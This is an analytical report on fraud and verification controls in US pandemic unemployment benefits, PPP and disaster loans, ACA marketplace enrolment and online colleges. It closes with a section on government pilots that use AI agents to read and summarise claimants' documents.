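The study is the strongest evidence on a single control, but "suspicious" refers to a pattern of spending, not confirmed fraud. People who receive benefits on prepaid cards tend to be poorer and are less likely to have a bank account, and someone without an account who owes rent may well empty the card the day the money arrives. Some of the 27% may therefore be honest people who failed the check or gave up on it. Many people could also have been paid weeks late without a statistically significant change in a state's total payments to ordinary cards.

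Only about a third of unemployment benefit went to debit cards, and thieves who used bank accounts may have behaved differently. The economists could not link cards belonging to the same person. To estimate national totals, they assumed that the other states and the other two-thirds of the money were similar, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The method can also overstate savings when fraud moves between states. If a thief gives up on Indiana and files in a state that has no check yet, payments to suspicious cards fall in Indiana and rise in the other state. Because the method compares the two, the rise makes Indiana's check look more effective. The check did protect Indiana, but the savings for the country as a whole would be less than 27%.

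#### Arizona

Arizona is the most dramatic example that supporters of identity proofing cite. After the state brought in ID.me in autumn 2020, new claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) fell within weeks from hundreds of thousands to a few thousand, a much larger drop than 27%.

Arizona's figure counts applications, whereas the study measured money that reached the cards, including on claims that had begun before the check. Some states at first applied the check only to new claimants. A thief with a script can file thousands of applications for almost nothing, and a state may already be refusing most of them. The fall in Arizona's applications is good evidence that most had come from people who could not or would not show their face, but it does not show how much the state would have paid them, or how many were honest applicants who were put off. By September 2021 Arizona had paid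 about $1.4 billion on PUA claims with warning signs, so the check came late.

### Criminals who went where the checks were weak

Labor Department and state officials told the Office of Inspector General that criminal groups adapt to each new control by changing their tactics and locations. These are firsthand accounts, and nobody appears to have measured how much fraud moved from one state to another.

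The linked claims in the 2022 audit suggest that thieves often filed in many states from the start, so they did not need to move from one to another. The 25 likely fraudsters were linked to 603 claims in 24 states, and 13 of those states paid. The person with the three-bedroom house was linked to claims in three states, and only California paid. A thief who files this way does not have to know in advance which state has the weakest checks. The thief can see which states pay and send them more claims, much as Sparrow's health insurance fraudsters learned from test claims.

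A state that introduced a check therefore mainly protected itself. Of the four audited states, only Michigan already used both the multi-state search for duplicate claims and the new identity service, but the search works poorly when few other states contribute data.

After PUA ended in September 2021, organised groups kept defrauding ordinary unemployment insurance with the same stolen identities and methods, though on a smaller scale than during the pandemic. By June 2023 the inspector general's agents had opened more than 200,000 matters, and prosecutors had charged over 1,350 people, fewer than one for every 140 matters. The usual five-year deadline for prosecuting this kind of fraud began to pass in early 2025.

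### Honest claimants who waited

While state agencies were paying thieves, at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic benefits. The Labor Department expects states to pay 87% of ordinary claimants within two or three weeks, and 48 of the 53 agencies missed that standard in the year after the law passed. One man had lost his home and car by the time his money came. Most of the delay came from the volume of claims and old computers, not from fraud checks.

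Identity checks then added another delay for some people. The Treasury estimated that most claimants could complete one within ten minutes. People who had no smartphone, or whose photograph the software rejected, had to join a video call with staff. In November 2022 the House Democrats investigating ID.me published evidence that it had played down how long people waited for those calls. The Treasury's estimate does not measure the longest waits, which often fell on people with no savings.

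Bank of America issued the benefit cards for California and several other states, and from autumn 2020 it used an automated filter to freeze accounts flagged for suspected fraud. In July 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank $225 million, finding that it had unlawfully frozen people's accounts and made it hard for them to get their money back. As with the false accusations in Michigan, honest people had to find somebody to complain to before anything changed.

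In March 2026, nearly $1 billion in unemployment benefits was still unclaimed or frozen on prepaid cards in 21 states, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito Testifies Before House Ways & Means* (2026). Officials want to recover the money for taxpayers as the proceeds of fraud, but it would include the benefits of any honest claimants whose cards a bank froze by mistake and who never managed to reach the bank.

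If a thief had already claimed unemployment benefits in someone's name, the real person could be refused when they lost their own job. The Labor Department therefore encouraged states to clear the victim's record by moving the thief's claim to a placeholder record with an invented identity. Five years later, in 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, publicised unemployment claims with strange dates as a discovery. Evermore (2025) replied in *Evermore Statement on Doge Tweets* that these were probably the placeholder records, and that the fraud behind them had been known since mid-2020.

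## Pandemic business loans in the United States

The CARES Act let businesses borrow on their own word, just as it let freelancers claim unemployment benefit. It created the Paycheck Protection Program, which made about 11.5 million loans worth $793 billion between April 2020 and the middle of 2021. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency in charge, had around 5,000 banks and other private lenders take the applications, on terms that gave them little reason to check borrowers carefully.

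### Lending without risk

A business could borrow two and a half times its average monthly payroll, counting at most $100,000 a year of any one salary. For example, a café that paid four people $30,000 a year each had a monthly payroll of $10,000 and could borrow $25,000. If it spent the money on wages, rent and a few other permitted costs, the government canceled the debt, which made the loan a grant in practice.

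*Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) describes how little the café's bank had at stake. The SBA guaranteed the whole loan, and a "hold harmless" clause protected any lender that had collected the borrower's signed statements, even if they turned out to be false. The bank earned a 5% fee on a loan of this size, or $1,250. After February 2021, the fee on loans up to $50,000 became half the loan or $2,500, whichever was smaller, so a lender would have earned $2,500 on the same loan. The change made very small loans, including fraudulent ones, more worthwhile for lenders.

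SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) puts the lenders' fees at about $46 billion. Congress gave the agency $1.5 billion to run all its pandemic programmes.

Most checking was to happen after loans were paid. The SBA could examine any loan, and borrowers had to keep their documents for years, but only loans above $2 million were certain to be audited. The rules allowed one loan per business in the first phase, yet by the end of August 2020 lenders had approved more than one for 4,260 borrowers, at a cost of about $692 million. In July 2021 a court sentenced Dinesh Sah to more than eleven years in prison for obtaining over $17 million with 15 false applications to eight lenders.

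The SBA ran a related programme without middlemen. Its COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans paid out $405 billion, including "advances" of $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, that recipients did not have to repay. The agency had lent to disaster victims for years, but in 2020 the law barred it from checking applications against tax records. Ware (2023), the SBA's inspector general, told Congress that more than $136 billion, about 33%, had gone to potentially fraudulent claims. The biggest warning sign was a shared or suspicious internet address, which accounted for $55.7 billion. The SBA accepted only $28 billion as likely fraud, and checked this against repayments. It expected 85.6% of borrowers to make at least one payment and another 8.1% to make none for ordinary reasons such as closing down, which left 6.3%, or about $24 billion. Shared internet addresses and single payments are both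 weak evidence of whether a claim was fraudulent, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

### Four warning signs

The SBA published details of every Paycheck Protection loan, so outsiders could also look for fraud. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched more than ten million loans for four warning signs and compared traditional banks with online lenders.

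One sign of fraud was a problem with the company's registration. American companies have to register with a state, and the economists flagged any that they could not find in the registers, that had dissolved before getting the loan, or that had registered after 15 February 2020, the date by which borrowers had to be in business. They flagged about 4.8% of loans to companies for one of these reasons.

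Another sign of possible fraud was several loans to one home address. A modest family house in suburban Chicago received 14 loans, each supposedly supporting ten jobs. Thirteen of the companies had registered shortly before lenders approved their loans.

The economists could also use the size of a loan and the number of employees to work out the pay a borrower was claiming per employee. Four people in another Chicago household each borrowed $20,833, exactly what somebody earning $100,000 a year could get. One said they worked in a nail salon but seemed to have no licence to do so. The economists flagged a loan if the pay it implied was more than three times the local average for the industry. Because the programme counted each salary only up to $100,000, this test could flag loans only in industries where local average pay was below $33,333.

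The last sign of fraud was a mismatch between two applications by the same business. The disaster advance depended on the number of employees, while the Paycheck Protection loan depended on total payroll, so a fraudster had a reason to invent staff only when applying for the advance. In the most common mismatch, a business listed ten employees on its application for the advance, which brought the full $10,000, and one on its loan application. Among borrowers who received both, this happened in 12.6% of cases at online lenders and 0.5% at traditional banks.

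All four signs can have innocent explanations. A register may spell a name differently, and two sisters may both run businesses from home. But innocent mistakes should be scattered at random, and the odds of a mismatch in jobs were about 14 times higher when a loan also had the high-pay sign. The economists then looked up criminal records for 150,000 borrowers and found that those with warning signs were more likely to have felony records. In many places, the number of loans to an industry also exceeded the number of businesses the census had counted in it.

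#### How much was fraud

In the 2021 version of the study, more than 1.8 million loans worth $76 billion had at least one sign of possible fraud. The share was 31.4% at online lenders and 11.6% at traditional ones. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, presented to Congress in July 2022, gives a lower total of 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion. It also gives a broader estimate of $117.3 billion, which counts the loans in excess of the census figures.

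Ware's estimate for the same programme was $64 billion. The two figures nearly match, which is reassuring, but both count loans that look suspicious. The SBA screened its own alerts on 3.7 million loans with a machine-learning model and staff reviews, and expected to end up with 223,000 likely frauds worth $7.4 billion. This figure is probably too low, because a reviewer who finds nothing conclusive in the file will usually clear the loan. It also came from the agency that ran the programme.

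Griffin also has a financial interest. He is an owner of Integra FEC and Integra Research Group, which do consulting, research and recovery work on financial fraud and stand to gain if governments pursue more of it. Integra Research Group supported the study. However, the loan data are public, so others can repeat most of the work, and the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2023. A congressional investigation later focused on many of the same lenders, and the SBA suspended some that the investigation named.

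The later review did little about the suspicious loans at first. By Griffin's count in 2022, the SBA was forgiving over 90% of them, and prosecutors had brought charges over fewer than one in 10,000. Morse defended paying first and deciding later who may keep the money, but that approach works only if someone makes those later decisions.

### Online lenders in 2021

The first loans went out on 3 April 2020, a week after the President signed the law. If haste had been the main problem, that month should have been among the worst. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, give the share of loans with a warning sign in the median county:

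| | April 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional lenders | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Online lenders | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the programme's most rushed month, online lenders looked only slightly worse than banks. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) report in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* that suspicious lending by online lenders rose fourfold between the start of the programme and 2021. Online lenders' share of all loans grew from under 5% in the first round to over 80% by May 2021. Lenders with many suspicious loans in 2020 made more loans in 2021, and a larger share of those were suspicious.

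The SBA, by contrast, says that 86% of the likely fraud in its pandemic programmes dates from 2020. That is weak evidence about Paycheck Protection loans, because the figure covers all four of the agency's relief schemes, and disaster loans made up $28 billion of the $36 billion total. The SBA also says that from January 2021 it screened every Paycheck Protection loan before payment, stopping 174,000 applications worth $3.7 billion. This is harder to reconcile with the economists' figures. Either the screening missed many bad loans, or some of the rise in warning signs had a cause other than fraud. For instance, about three-quarters of the online lenders' loans in 2021 went to first-time borrowers, and the pay that their borrowers claimed rose from 1.2 times the local average to twice the average. But online lenders had more warning signs than banks even among similar borrowers, so a change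 in who was applying cannot be the full explanation.

The fees are one explanation. The four online lenders that made the most loans each earned about $1 billion in fees. In McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, Kruger objects to using a middleman who loses nothing when a borrower commits fraud. But banks had the same guarantee and the same fees, so these incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

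#### Square and Intuit

Two online lenders, Square, which handles card payments for small shops, and Intuit, which sells accounting software, had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans in the study. Capital One, which the economists also classed as an online lender, had low rates on several of the signs. Griffin told Congress that online lending in itself "does not appear to be the problem". He pointed out that Square and Intuit already had reputations to protect and many existing customers.

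This is useful evidence about automation because Square and Intuit also lent through software, under the same rules and for the same fees as the lenders with the worst records. A plausible reason for the difference is that they knew more about their applicants. A company that has processed a shop's card payments for two years has a record of its trading, which a thief who invented a business in April 2020 could not supply. Identity proofing, which cut payments to suspicious cards in the unemployment system, would show only that the owner is a real person.

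The comparison is not an experiment, so businesses that already used Square may have been more honest, or more likely to be real, than those that found a lender through an advertisement. Lending mainly to known customers would have left out many of the businesses that most needed help. Other economists have found that online lenders reached more Black-owned firms and more areas with few bank branches. Petralia, an executive at the online lender Kabbage, told Morning Consult that the company's job had been to get money to as many customers as possible, and that too many "gates" would have kept out people in need.

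### How the methods spread

The share of loans with a warning sign of fraud varied widely by county, from 31.7% in Cook County, which includes Chicago, to 6.1% in Los Angeles County. Griffin and his co-authors suspected that people were learning to cheat from their friends, and tested this in *Is Fraud Contagious?*.

They used data on the number of Facebook friendships between each pair of American zip codes (postal districts). For each zip code, they averaged the level of suspicious lending in other places, giving more weight to places where its residents had more friends. This average strongly predicted suspicious lending in the zip code itself. Being physically close to a hotspot made almost no difference once they accounted for friendships.

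The timing is also consistent with suspicious lending spreading between friends. The economists identified the tenth of zip codes with the most suspicious lending in the programme's first month. Among the other zip codes, they paired ones that had started with equally low rates of suspicious lending, but where residents of one had many friends in the early hotspots and residents of the other had few. By the end of the programme, 35% of loans in the well-connected zip codes had a warning sign, compared with less than 20% in the others.

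Friends tend to be alike, so two poor neighbourhoods might have both more friendships with each other and more fraud, without people in either learning fraud from the other. But the result hardly changed when the economists allowed for income, race, education and several other characteristics. It also held when they used only friendships between places more than 500 miles apart, which rules out a local advertising campaign or a crooked agent working in one city. Similarities they did not measure could still explain the result.

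The loans themselves contain more direct evidence of copying. In Illinois, Cross River Bank made 4,299 loans of exactly $20,000 to supposed insurance agencies, nearly all with one employee. It made another 938 loans of the same amount to supposed crop farms, mostly with eight employees each. The farm loans were clustered in Cook County, which has little farming. The same combinations of lender, industry, amount and staff turned up more often in counties whose residents had many friends in Cook County. It seems unlikely that applicants in different places would independently choose eight employees and $20,000, even if similar neighbourhoods may have similar amounts of fraud.

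The economists also looked for people passing on instructions. They collected the member lists of 136 public social media groups about pandemic relief, all on one large platform, and matched 17,615 members to loans by name. A check of 200 matches found at least 86% correct. Some groups helped people fill in forms. Others advertised "sauce" and "methods", meaning recipes for getting money, and sold the documents needed. Members of the second kind of group had far more suspicious loans. That does not prove that the groups taught them, since people who already meant to cheat would look for such groups. But members also tended to use the online lender their group discussed most, which suggests that they took its advice.

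People seem to have applied what they learned in one programme to others. Counties with more suspicious business loans also had unusually many unemployment claims from March to late 2020, although employment there had fallen no further than elsewhere. No such difference existed before the pandemic. In 2022 and 2023, people from the groups with the most suspicious loans were more likely than others to join groups about a pandemic tax credit for employers, which the IRS had warned was open to false claims.

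If recipes spread in this way, a missing check costs more each month as more people learn about it. That would help explain why the programme's worst month came a year after its hurried launch.

### A paperwork rule above $150,000

The SBA cites two grant programmes it launched in 2021, for restaurants and for entertainment venues, as evidence that early checks work. It verified applicants' tax records before paying, and estimated likely fraud at 0.75% of the restaurant money and 0.33% of the venue money. But by the same measure, its estimate for the Paycheck Protection Program, $7.4 billion, is about 0.9% of the money lent. The comparison is weak evidence for early checks unless the loan estimate is much too low.

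Aman-Rana and her co-authors found a better test inside the loan programme. In the second phase, which began in January 2021, a business could borrow again if its revenue in 2020 had fallen by more than 25% from the year before. Every borrower had to meet this condition, but only businesses asking for more than $150,000 had to send proof with the application, such as a tax return or bank statements. The others had to keep it in case the SBA asked. In the first phase, the paperwork had been the same for loans of every size.

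Aman-Rana and colleagues sorted the businesses that came back for a second loan by the size of their first. Those that had borrowed more than $150,000 would need to send proof if they asked for a similar amount again, and those that had borrowed less would not. The economists used the first loan because a business could choose the size of its second to avoid the rule. They measured the rule's effect as the extra fall in irregularities among the larger borrowers compared with the smaller ones.

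The economists flagged a loan as irregular mainly if the business received several loans in the same phase or if the loan was too big for the number of employees on the application. They calculated a maximum of about $30,000 per employee, which is two and a half months of a $100,000 salary ($20,833) plus $9,166 for benefits. A firm with ten employees could therefore get at most about $300,000, so a loan of $350,000 would be about $50,000 too much.

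About 1% of loans in the first phase were excessive, and multiple loans were also rare. The rule cut the chance of an excessive loan by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of multiple loans by 0.2 points, which are large reductions from low starting points.

#### Gathering under the line

The economists found that in the second phase an unusual number of loans fell between $136,000 and $150,000, and unusually few fell just above $150,000. The first phase had no such cluster, so some businesses evidently asked for less to avoid sending documents.

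Businesses may have stayed under $150,000 simply to avoid the paperwork, but dishonest ones also avoided handing over evidence against themselves. If fear of being caught mattered more than effort, cheats should be over-represented in the cluster below that line, and they were. Businesses whose first loan had been too big were roughly 2.5 times as likely as other businesses to end up there, although this was uncommon even among them. About 90% of large borrowers with no irregularities borrowed more than $150,000 again.

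The suspect businesses were more likely than others to return to the programme, and they reported more employees than before. However, they asked for about $18,000 less per employee. Even those that had fallen below the threshold had fewer irregularities than in the first phase.

The rule reduced excessive payments by an average of $3,551 for each of 209,482 businesses, or $744 million in total. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that applying it in the first phase as well would have saved $1.5 billion overall, if nothing else had changed. That condition might well not have held in April 2020, because lenders would have had to read the documents while businesses were running out of cash.

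#### What the measures miss

The test for excessive loans relies on the borrower's own figures, so a thief who invents ten employees and asks for the right amount for ten passes it. The 14 companies at the Chicago house would probably also have passed the test for multiple loans, because each had a different name. Aman-Rana and colleagues acknowledge that they miss frauds like these and do not try to estimate the total. But some excessive loans were probably honest mistakes, such as a wrong number of employees, and a rule that makes borrowers recheck their accounts would reduce those as well as fraud.

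The SBA's general screening, which covered loans of every size, also began in January 2021. Excessive loans had been concentrated among larger borrowers, so the screening would have caught more of them in that group and may account for some of the $744 million. When the economists compared only businesses that had first borrowed between $100,000 and $200,000, which should be more alike, the effect was smaller but still there. The clustering under $150,000 is better evidence, because screening that applied to everyone gave borrowers no reason to stay under that figure.

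The study has less evidence about honest businesses. Most kept borrowing as before, which suggests that firms that already filed tax returns had little trouble providing the documents. It has no data on how long firms took to find the documents, or on any that gave up. Freelancers with patchy records, like many of those who claimed pandemic unemployment benefits, might have found it much harder.

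The savings were also small, at about 0.1% of the money lent and little more than 1% of the $64.2 billion in loans with warning signs. Much of this was due to the threshold. Half of all loans at online lenders were for less than $19,000, so the rule left out nearly all the lending where Griffin and his co-authors found the most signs of fraud.

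## Fake applicants in health insurance marketplaces and online colleges

Online lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program collected a fee on every loan and lost nothing if the borrower was a fraud. American brokers who sign people up for subsidised health insurance work on similar terms. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, and people began buying insurance under it in late 2013, so this service was not rushed out in an emergency. GAO still got fictitious applicants approved for the subsidy in 2014, and could still do so in 2025.

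### How the subsidy works

The Affordable Care Act set up marketplaces, websites where people without employer insurance can compare and buy private plans. Some states run their own, and about 30 use the federal one, HealthCare.gov, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. Most buyers qualify for a tax credit that depends on their household income, and the government can pay it directly to the insurer in advance each month. In GAO testimony titled *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, Bagdoyan (2025) put these payments at nearly $124 billion for 2024, for about 19.5 million people.

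An applicant enters a name, a Social Security number, citizenship and the income they expect for the year. Software called the Data Services Hub compares these with records from agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the IRS. No agency has records of future income, so the software can only compare the applicant's estimate with past income.

If the data do not match, the marketplace asks for documents and usually pays the subsidy in the meantime. The law gives applicants 90 days to provide them, and until 2025, regulations added another 60 days for proof of income. When enrollees file their next tax return, they have to reconcile the advance payments with the credit their actual income justified. British tax credits worked in much the same way. But an invented person never files a tax return, and GAO found no sign of reconciliation for more than $21 billion of the 2023 payments,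 about 32% of the money paid for people who had given a Social Security number. Many of the enrollees with no sign of reconciliation may have been eligible and failed to file.

### Twenty people who did not exist

In October 2024 GAO submitted applications for four invented people, some with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The federal marketplace approved all four for fully subsidised insurance in November and December, at a cost of about $2,350 a month.

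Two of the four applied on HealthCare.gov, failed the online identity check, and passed after GAO sent fake identity documents. The other two phoned brokers, who applied through private websites connected to the marketplace. Nobody asked these two for proof of identity, but the brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers, and a rule introduced that month was meant to block such applications. Each broker called the marketplace's call centre, got the applicant's permission to continue without them, and persuaded the staff to accept the application.

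The marketplace asked three of the four applicants for documents. GAO sent almost none, which made no difference because the deadlines fell after the coverage had ended. The marketplace wrote to one applicant that it had confirmed their income, using documents that GAO had never sent.

GAO then applied for 2025 coverage for 20 invented people, including the first four. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO abandoned the other application when the broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one person's insurance for lack of proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a total cost of more than $10,000 a month. In similar GAO tests for 2014 to 2016, federal and state marketplaces also approved the fake applicants, and nearly all of them kept their insurance after sending fake documents or none.

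The tests were small, and GAO warns against generalising from them. They show that fake applicants can enrol, but not how many have. Someone applying under an invented identity would gain little, because the money goes to the insurer, and brokers have a stronger motive for fraud.

### Real people who never agreed

Brokers earn $5 to $30 a month for each person they enrol, according to *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a federal health department paper by Nelson, Malani and colleagues. Brokers handled 78% of the plans that people actively chose in 2024, up from 55% in 2021. A broker who secretly enrolled 1,000 people would earn $5,000 to $30,000 a month. The government would pay insurers about $530,000 for the same month, at the 2024 average of roughly $530 a person.

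Real people are more useful to a dishonest broker than invented ones because their details match the records. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that brokers must get a customer's consent, but those using the private websites generally only had to declare that they had it, for instance by ticking a box. CMS did not routinely check for proof of consent. Any of about 96,000 registered brokers could also look up any customer by name and date of birth and see the household's income, employment, contact details and the last four digits of each person's Social Security number. In 2024 some logins were used to run 600 to 1,000 searches in a day, or to submit more than 800 enrolments, which suggested that people were sharing them.

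Victims often found out late because a free plan has no monthly bill. Some learned at a doctor's visit that their plan had changed. Others got an IRS letter about a subsidy they had never heard of.

Bagdoyan's team counted an application as a likely case if at least three different brokers had acted on it for the same starting date. It found at least 30,000 for 2023 and 160,000 for 2024, or about 1.5% of relevant applications in 2024. This strict test misses any broker who enrols a stranger once if no other broker acts on the application.

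Complaints give a wider but less consistent picture:

| Complaints of enrolment or plan changes without consent | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January to October, counted by CMS | 180,750 | 124,533 |
| Whole year, reported by KFF Health News | 229,734 | 341,906 |

CMS had earlier announced about 275,000 complaints for the first eight months of 2024 alone, using a different method. According to GAO, the number of complaints that CMS later confirmed rose more than fourfold between 2023 and 2025. The fall in CMS's own series is therefore weak evidence that the problem was shrinking. But the rise in the other counts could partly reflect old fraud, since people complain when they discover it, and CMS reported that many of its 2025 cancellations involved fraudulent policies that had renewed automatically.

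### What a database match can prove

Some of GAO's invented applicants had numbers that could not match any record. The software detected at least some of the mismatches, but the marketplace enrolled the applicants anyway because a mismatch led only to a request for documents. The brokers' victims were real people, and their details could match perfectly because they were true. Stricter matching would have stopped some of the invented applicants but would not have protected the brokers' victims.

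A match shows that the data agree, but the person they describe may not have made the application or even know about it. A match can also mislead when the applicant is invented but the Social Security number is real. GAO found over 19,000 numbers on 2023 enrolments that, according to federal death records, belonged to dead people with different names and birth dates. Some may be synthetic identities, in which a thief combines a real number with invented personal details, and others may be typing errors.

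To check whether someone consented, the marketplace has to contact them through a channel the broker does not control. From July 2024 CMS blocked brokers from changing the enrolment of another broker's customer unless the customer joined a three-way call with the call centre. But staff confirmed the customer's identity with details such as name, address and date of birth, which a broker could give to an accomplice. CMS officials told GAO that impostors had posed as customers on these calls. KFF Health News' *Trump Team Claims Successes Against ACA Fraud While Pushing for More Controls* adds that regulators had received reports of brokers using AI to impersonate customers.

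California, Georgia and New Mexico, which run their own marketplaces, require customers to approve a broker with a one-time passcode (California also accepts a three-way call). Officials in two of these states and five outside organisations told GAO that unauthorised enrolment was not a significant issue in state marketplaces. That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of people involved rather than a measurement.

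A passcode works only if it goes to the real customer's phone. GAO found the same phone number or email address on many different federal applications, and some of these seemed to belong to brokers. When somebody changed a customer's contact details, CMS sent a notice only to the new address. A thief who enrols a person with no existing record can supply their own phone number, so the first enrolment needs identity proofing as well as a passcode.

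### Why known weaknesses lasted

In a 2018 assessment, CMS named brokers stealing people's personal details to enrol them secretly as the greatest fraud risk to the federal marketplace. Seven years later, GAO found that CMS had neither updated the assessment nor used it to develop an anti-fraud strategy.

There were reasons for some of the delay. CMS allows a Social Security number to be used more than once because a thief or a typing error might otherwise shut out its real owner. This happened to taxpayers when the IRS rejected their returns as duplicates of a thief's. CMS told GAO that it removes duplicates monthly and that its requests for documents should catch the rest, but one number was used for more than 125 insurance policies in 2023, which suggests that the requests did not always do so.

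CMS suspended 850 brokers in 2024 on suspicion of misconduct but had reinstated all of them by May 2025, saying it needed to follow its legal procedures better. It considered adding controls before people chose plans for 2026 but decided not to, because other rules were in doubt.

Nobody in the transaction had much reason to object, since the broker earned a commission, the insurer received a premium, and the customer paid nothing and often knew nothing about it. Nelson and colleagues blame temporary policies for making this profitable. From 2021 larger subsidies made standard plans free for people just above the poverty line, and the government later let them enrol all year round and relaxed several checks. The timing partly supports this explanation, because large numbers of complaints came only after the free plans were introduced, although GAO's invented applicants had been getting coverage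 since 2014.

#### The case for easy enrolment

Every added check also keeps out some of the people the subsidy is for. CMS estimated that the tighter rules it proposed in 2025 would cut improper spending by $11 billion but cause 750,000 to 2 million people to lose their insurance, according to Axios' *Trump administration ditches Biden-era ACA flexibilities* (2025). Some of those people would have been ineligible, but a person with three part-time jobs has more trouble proving next year's income than a broker has forging a document. Someone who gives up on the paperwork and then falls ill may lose far more than the government does from a wrong payment.

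The eligibility rules are also harsh on poor adults in states that did not expand Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people. Those below the poverty line can get neither Medicaid nor, usually, the subsidy. Brian Blase, whose Paragon Health Institute has published high estimates of marketplace fraud, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this gives people an incentive to overestimate their income. Doing so may well be fraud, but a person trying to get insurance this way is quite different from a broker inventing a customer.

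CMS's new rule, issued in June 2025, ended year-round enrolment for people on low incomes, but a federal judge, Brendan Hurson, put several other parts on hold. He questioned the data behind the government's claims of widespread fraud and wrote that many of the measures lacked evidence that they would reduce it. Congress, which had more latitude than CMS, passed a law that year requiring marketplaces to verify some facts before paying the subsidy. CMS adopted further checks for 2027, and its parent department, HHS, told GAO in July 2026 that it was preparing a one-time confirmation for customers, such as a passcode.

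#### How many enrolments were false

Nelson and colleagues estimate that 5.6 million people were improperly enrolled in 2025, which would be far more than the cases GAO detected. They took the growth in enrolment since 2019, subtracted the people they thought had moved from other insurance or had been uninsured, and classed the rest as improper, so their estimate includes any properly enrolled people they failed to subtract.

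They have better evidence that some of these customers were phantoms. In 2024, 40% of people in plans that were free to those on the lowest incomes made no medical claim all year, while in plans with even a modest premium the share mostly stayed under 25%. Healthy people who took free insurance and never needed it would account for some of that gap. Their explanation for the 2.9 million fall in enrolment between February 2025 and February 2026 is weaker, because they attribute all of it to the removal of improper customers. Over the same period the larger subsidies expired and the average premium payment rose 58% to $178 a month, according to Word & Brown's *Trump Administration Blames Fraud Crackdown For ACA Coverage Drop* (2026), so some people must have left because of the cost. Nelson also heads the office that oversees the marketplaces.

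On 31 August 2026 CMS cancelled about 315,000 enrolments covering more than 760,000 people, saying it had confirmed that nobody had authorised them. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (Appleby, 2026) reports, citing insurance industry sources, that CMS has since reinstated a small number of people. More may come forward when they try to use their insurance. Policy experts suspected that some of those cancelled had simply not opened a letter or answered a call. CMS put another 419,000 sign-ups under scrutiny and asked insurers to report which customers did not respond. Fake applicants would be expected not to respond, but Michigan's experience with unanswered questionnaires shows that many real people don't respond either.

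### Ghost students

At colleges that teach online and admit nearly everyone, thieves also exploit checks that match records without confirming who is applying. A thief applies in a stolen name to both the college and the federal student aid programme. Because the stolen details match the government's records, the aid goes to the college, which deducts its fees and passes the rest to the applicant for living costs. Community colleges such as California's attract thieves because their low fees leave more of the grant to steal.

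Unlike benefits offices, colleges can check whether a student does any work. They usually drop students who never take part in a class, often before paying out all the aid. A person running fifty fake students used to have to write fifty sets of assignments. A language model can now write introductory coursework and discussion posts in seconds, which makes this check much easier to pass. Money Talks News' *‘Operation Ghostbusters’* (2026) reported that thieves had also used AI to fill in enrolment applications under stolen identities.

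Federal prosecutors charged five people in October 2026 with posing as students to take aid. Investigators estimated the thefts at about $200 million, according to The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers after millions stolen* (2026), and Money Talks News reported that losses could reach several hundred million. These are early estimates from people building a case. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) reported that investigators widened their inquiry in November.

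In 2025 the Education Department began requiring some first-time applicants for aid to show photo identification in person or on a live video call. This checks for a real person as well as a matching record, and similar checks reduced payments to suspicious cards in the pandemic unemployment programmes. By June 2026 the administration had announced that it caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in recent months, according to The College Fix's *Trump admin caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in past months* (2026). That total does not show how much the identity rule contributed. The check also burdens real students who lack current photo identification or a good enough connection for a video call, at the time when tuition is due.

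## AI agents in casework: what agencies have deployed by late 2026

Thieves now use language models to write coursework for ghost students. Public agencies are adopting the same technology, mainly to read what claimants send in. American and British agencies usually stress that a person still makes the decision, but this is less reassuring if that person sees only what the software has picked out.

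Some of these systems only summarise a file, and some recommend an outcome. Others could carry out a decision once an employee approves it, or decide alone.

| System | What it may do | Outside material it reads | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS agent for suspected fraud | Read, summarise, build the case | Taxpayers' letters and documents | IRS employee | Pilot, no launch date |
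| Home Office summaries of asylum interviews | Read and summarise | Interview transcripts | Caseworker | In use since April 2026 |
| New Mexico's Medicaid document reader | Read and help verify | Pay stubs, timesheets, class schedules | State staff, according to officials | Planned for the 2027 work checks |
| British travel permits | Decide alone | Travellers' applications | Software | In use |

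No system in the table issues a payment or a refusal when an employee clicks to approve one. The IRS agent comes closest because it takes a case up to the decision.

### The IRS pilot

Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's work on return integrity, described the pilot at a conference in November 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). The IRS detects suspected fraud without the agent. Machine-learning models pick out tax returns with anomalies, and the IRS groups these and compares them with other data to find those at high risk of identity theft or fraud. Clifford thinks the agency is already "pretty good" at this. The slow part comes afterwards, when staff have to write to people and read what they send back.

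If the IRS flags a tax return and asks for proof of wages, the taxpayer might post back a letter, a W-2 and a dozen pay stubs. An employee would normally sort and read the pages and work out whether they answer the question. In the pilot, the agent organises, reads and summarises the correspondence, builds a case and hands it to an employee "at the point where it's really ready to make a decision". Clifford said that people will always make the judgments.

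Clifford gave no launch date. The IRS intends to extend the agent to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful", but Clifford gave no figures for how many cases it has handled or how often its summaries are wrong.

The error rate matters because many of the letters will come from honest people whose returns the IRS flagged by mistake. If the agent leaves out the one pay stub that proves Dana's job, the employee may refuse an honest claim without ever knowing the proof was in the file.

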